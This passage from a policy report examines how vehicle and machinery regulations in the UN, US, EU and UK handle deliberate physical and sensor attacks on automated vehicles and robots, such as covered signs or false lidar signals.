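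ISO/SAE 21434 can help close this gap because it lets analysts rate an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires, without knowing how often it occurs. Putting a bag over a sign takes a minute and no expertise, so it would get the highest feasibility rating if analysts rated it. The company can record the result in its UL 4600 safety argument, which covers the whole product. Someone still has to be responsible for hazards that people deliberately create outside the car. These include the Denver cones, since the software recognised them correctly and no hacking was involved.

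### The UN regulation on automated driving

The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first international regulation for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) predicted that it would enter into force about a month later, but as of early December it had not. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to what will probably become Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will be adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027.

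The regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. This format is fairly well suited to dealing with deliberate attacks because a company can revise its argument whenever somebody breaks one of its assumptions, while a fixed list of tests cannot keep up with people who invent new attacks.

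In its comments on the draft, Consumer Reports (2026) warned that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a documentation exercise in which manufacturers alone decide what is safe enough. The group also wanted regulators to explain how they would measure whether a system meets the draft's benchmark of being as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

Attacks make it harder to use a careful human driver as the benchmark. Such a driver might not stop at a junction where someone has removed the stop sign, but would recognise a sign with a few stickers on it, so the car has to meet a higher standard in the second case. The benchmark doesn't cover false lidar signals, because people don't have lidar.

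Officials are still working out the details. A UN cybersecurity group's September agenda included a review of the new regulation's cyber and software requirements, as well as changes to Regulation 155 for remotely operated vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October, British officials identified requirements in Regulation 185 that had no matching provision for assessing them. They also suggested possible new rules on what a vehicle should do when it expects remote help and doesn't get it, which would matter if someone jammed the connection.

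Japan proposed technical requirements for lamps at the front and rear that show when a vehicle is driving itself. GlobalAutoRegs reports that about 70 per cent of people surveyed in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany supported making this visible. The lamps would help police officers but, like visible logos and sensors, would also show pedestrians which cars are easy to exploit. Officials should therefore consider misuse before they make the lamps compulsory.

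### American, European and British rules

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts afterwards by investigating defects and ordering recalls. The US helped draft a parallel UN text, Global Technical Regulation 26, but that text doesn't change American law by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides through its own procedures whether to adopt all or part of such a text, and has to give notice of its reasons if it can't.

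American law requires vehicles to be free of "unreasonable risk", and the Jeep recall of 2015 shows that a company may have to repair a security flaw before anyone has been hurt. But no federal safety standard sets cybersecurity requirements for cars. In July 2026 NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and invited comments until July 2027. The 15 or so proposed topics include work zones, remote assistance and emergency responders, but none is named after cybersecurity or tampering. Starting with model year 2027, a Commerce Department rule restricts automated-driving software with links to China or Russia. The rule addresses the risk from hostile suppliers, but it does not cover attacks by bystanders.

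Crash reports could give regulators more information about attacks. Consumer Reports asked for reports to state whether a car had left its operational design domain, whether a system had failed, whether remote staff were involved and how many miles the fleet had driven. These requests are sensible, but a company could meet all of them without recording that a covered sign caused the crash. A separate question about suspected interference would help, provided that companies kept the raw sensor data long enough for investigators to check the answer.

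The EU approves vehicles before they go on sale. Under its rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, manufacturers are expected to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks to passengers and other road users. Since July 2024, nearly all new cars sold in the EU have also had to meet Regulation 155. An approval authority therefore examines both the safety argument and the security process, and can ask how they fit together. If different specialists examine them separately, both groups may still overlook the covered sign.

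Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, not to assign blame. If someone caused an incident by covering a road sign, the inspectors could examine why the car relied on that single sign, even after a court had convicted the person.

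### Machinery rules for robots

Most robots fall outside these vehicle rules. In the EU, a new Machinery Regulation replaces the old directive on 20 January 2027 and covers many industrial, delivery and humanoid robots. Where the risks justify it, control systems must withstand both unintended outside influences and reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. Because the same requirement covers accidents and attacks, it is harder for one of a manufacturer's teams to leave the problem to another.

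The regulation also requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption, and machines have to keep evidence of interventions in their software. An independent body has to assess any machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour that performs a safety function, such as detecting people. If somebody might smear sauce on a robot's sensors, the manufacturer would need to show that the robot detects the obstruction and responds safely. The meaning of "reasonably foreseeable" is still open to argument, and manufacturers will probably use technical standards and past incidents to interpret it.

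The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds a duty to report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning due within 24 hours. That duty began in September 2026, and most of the Act's design requirements apply from December 2027. Robots put on the market before the new machinery rules apply can stay in use without meeting them, so many robots with older designs will keep working among people for years.
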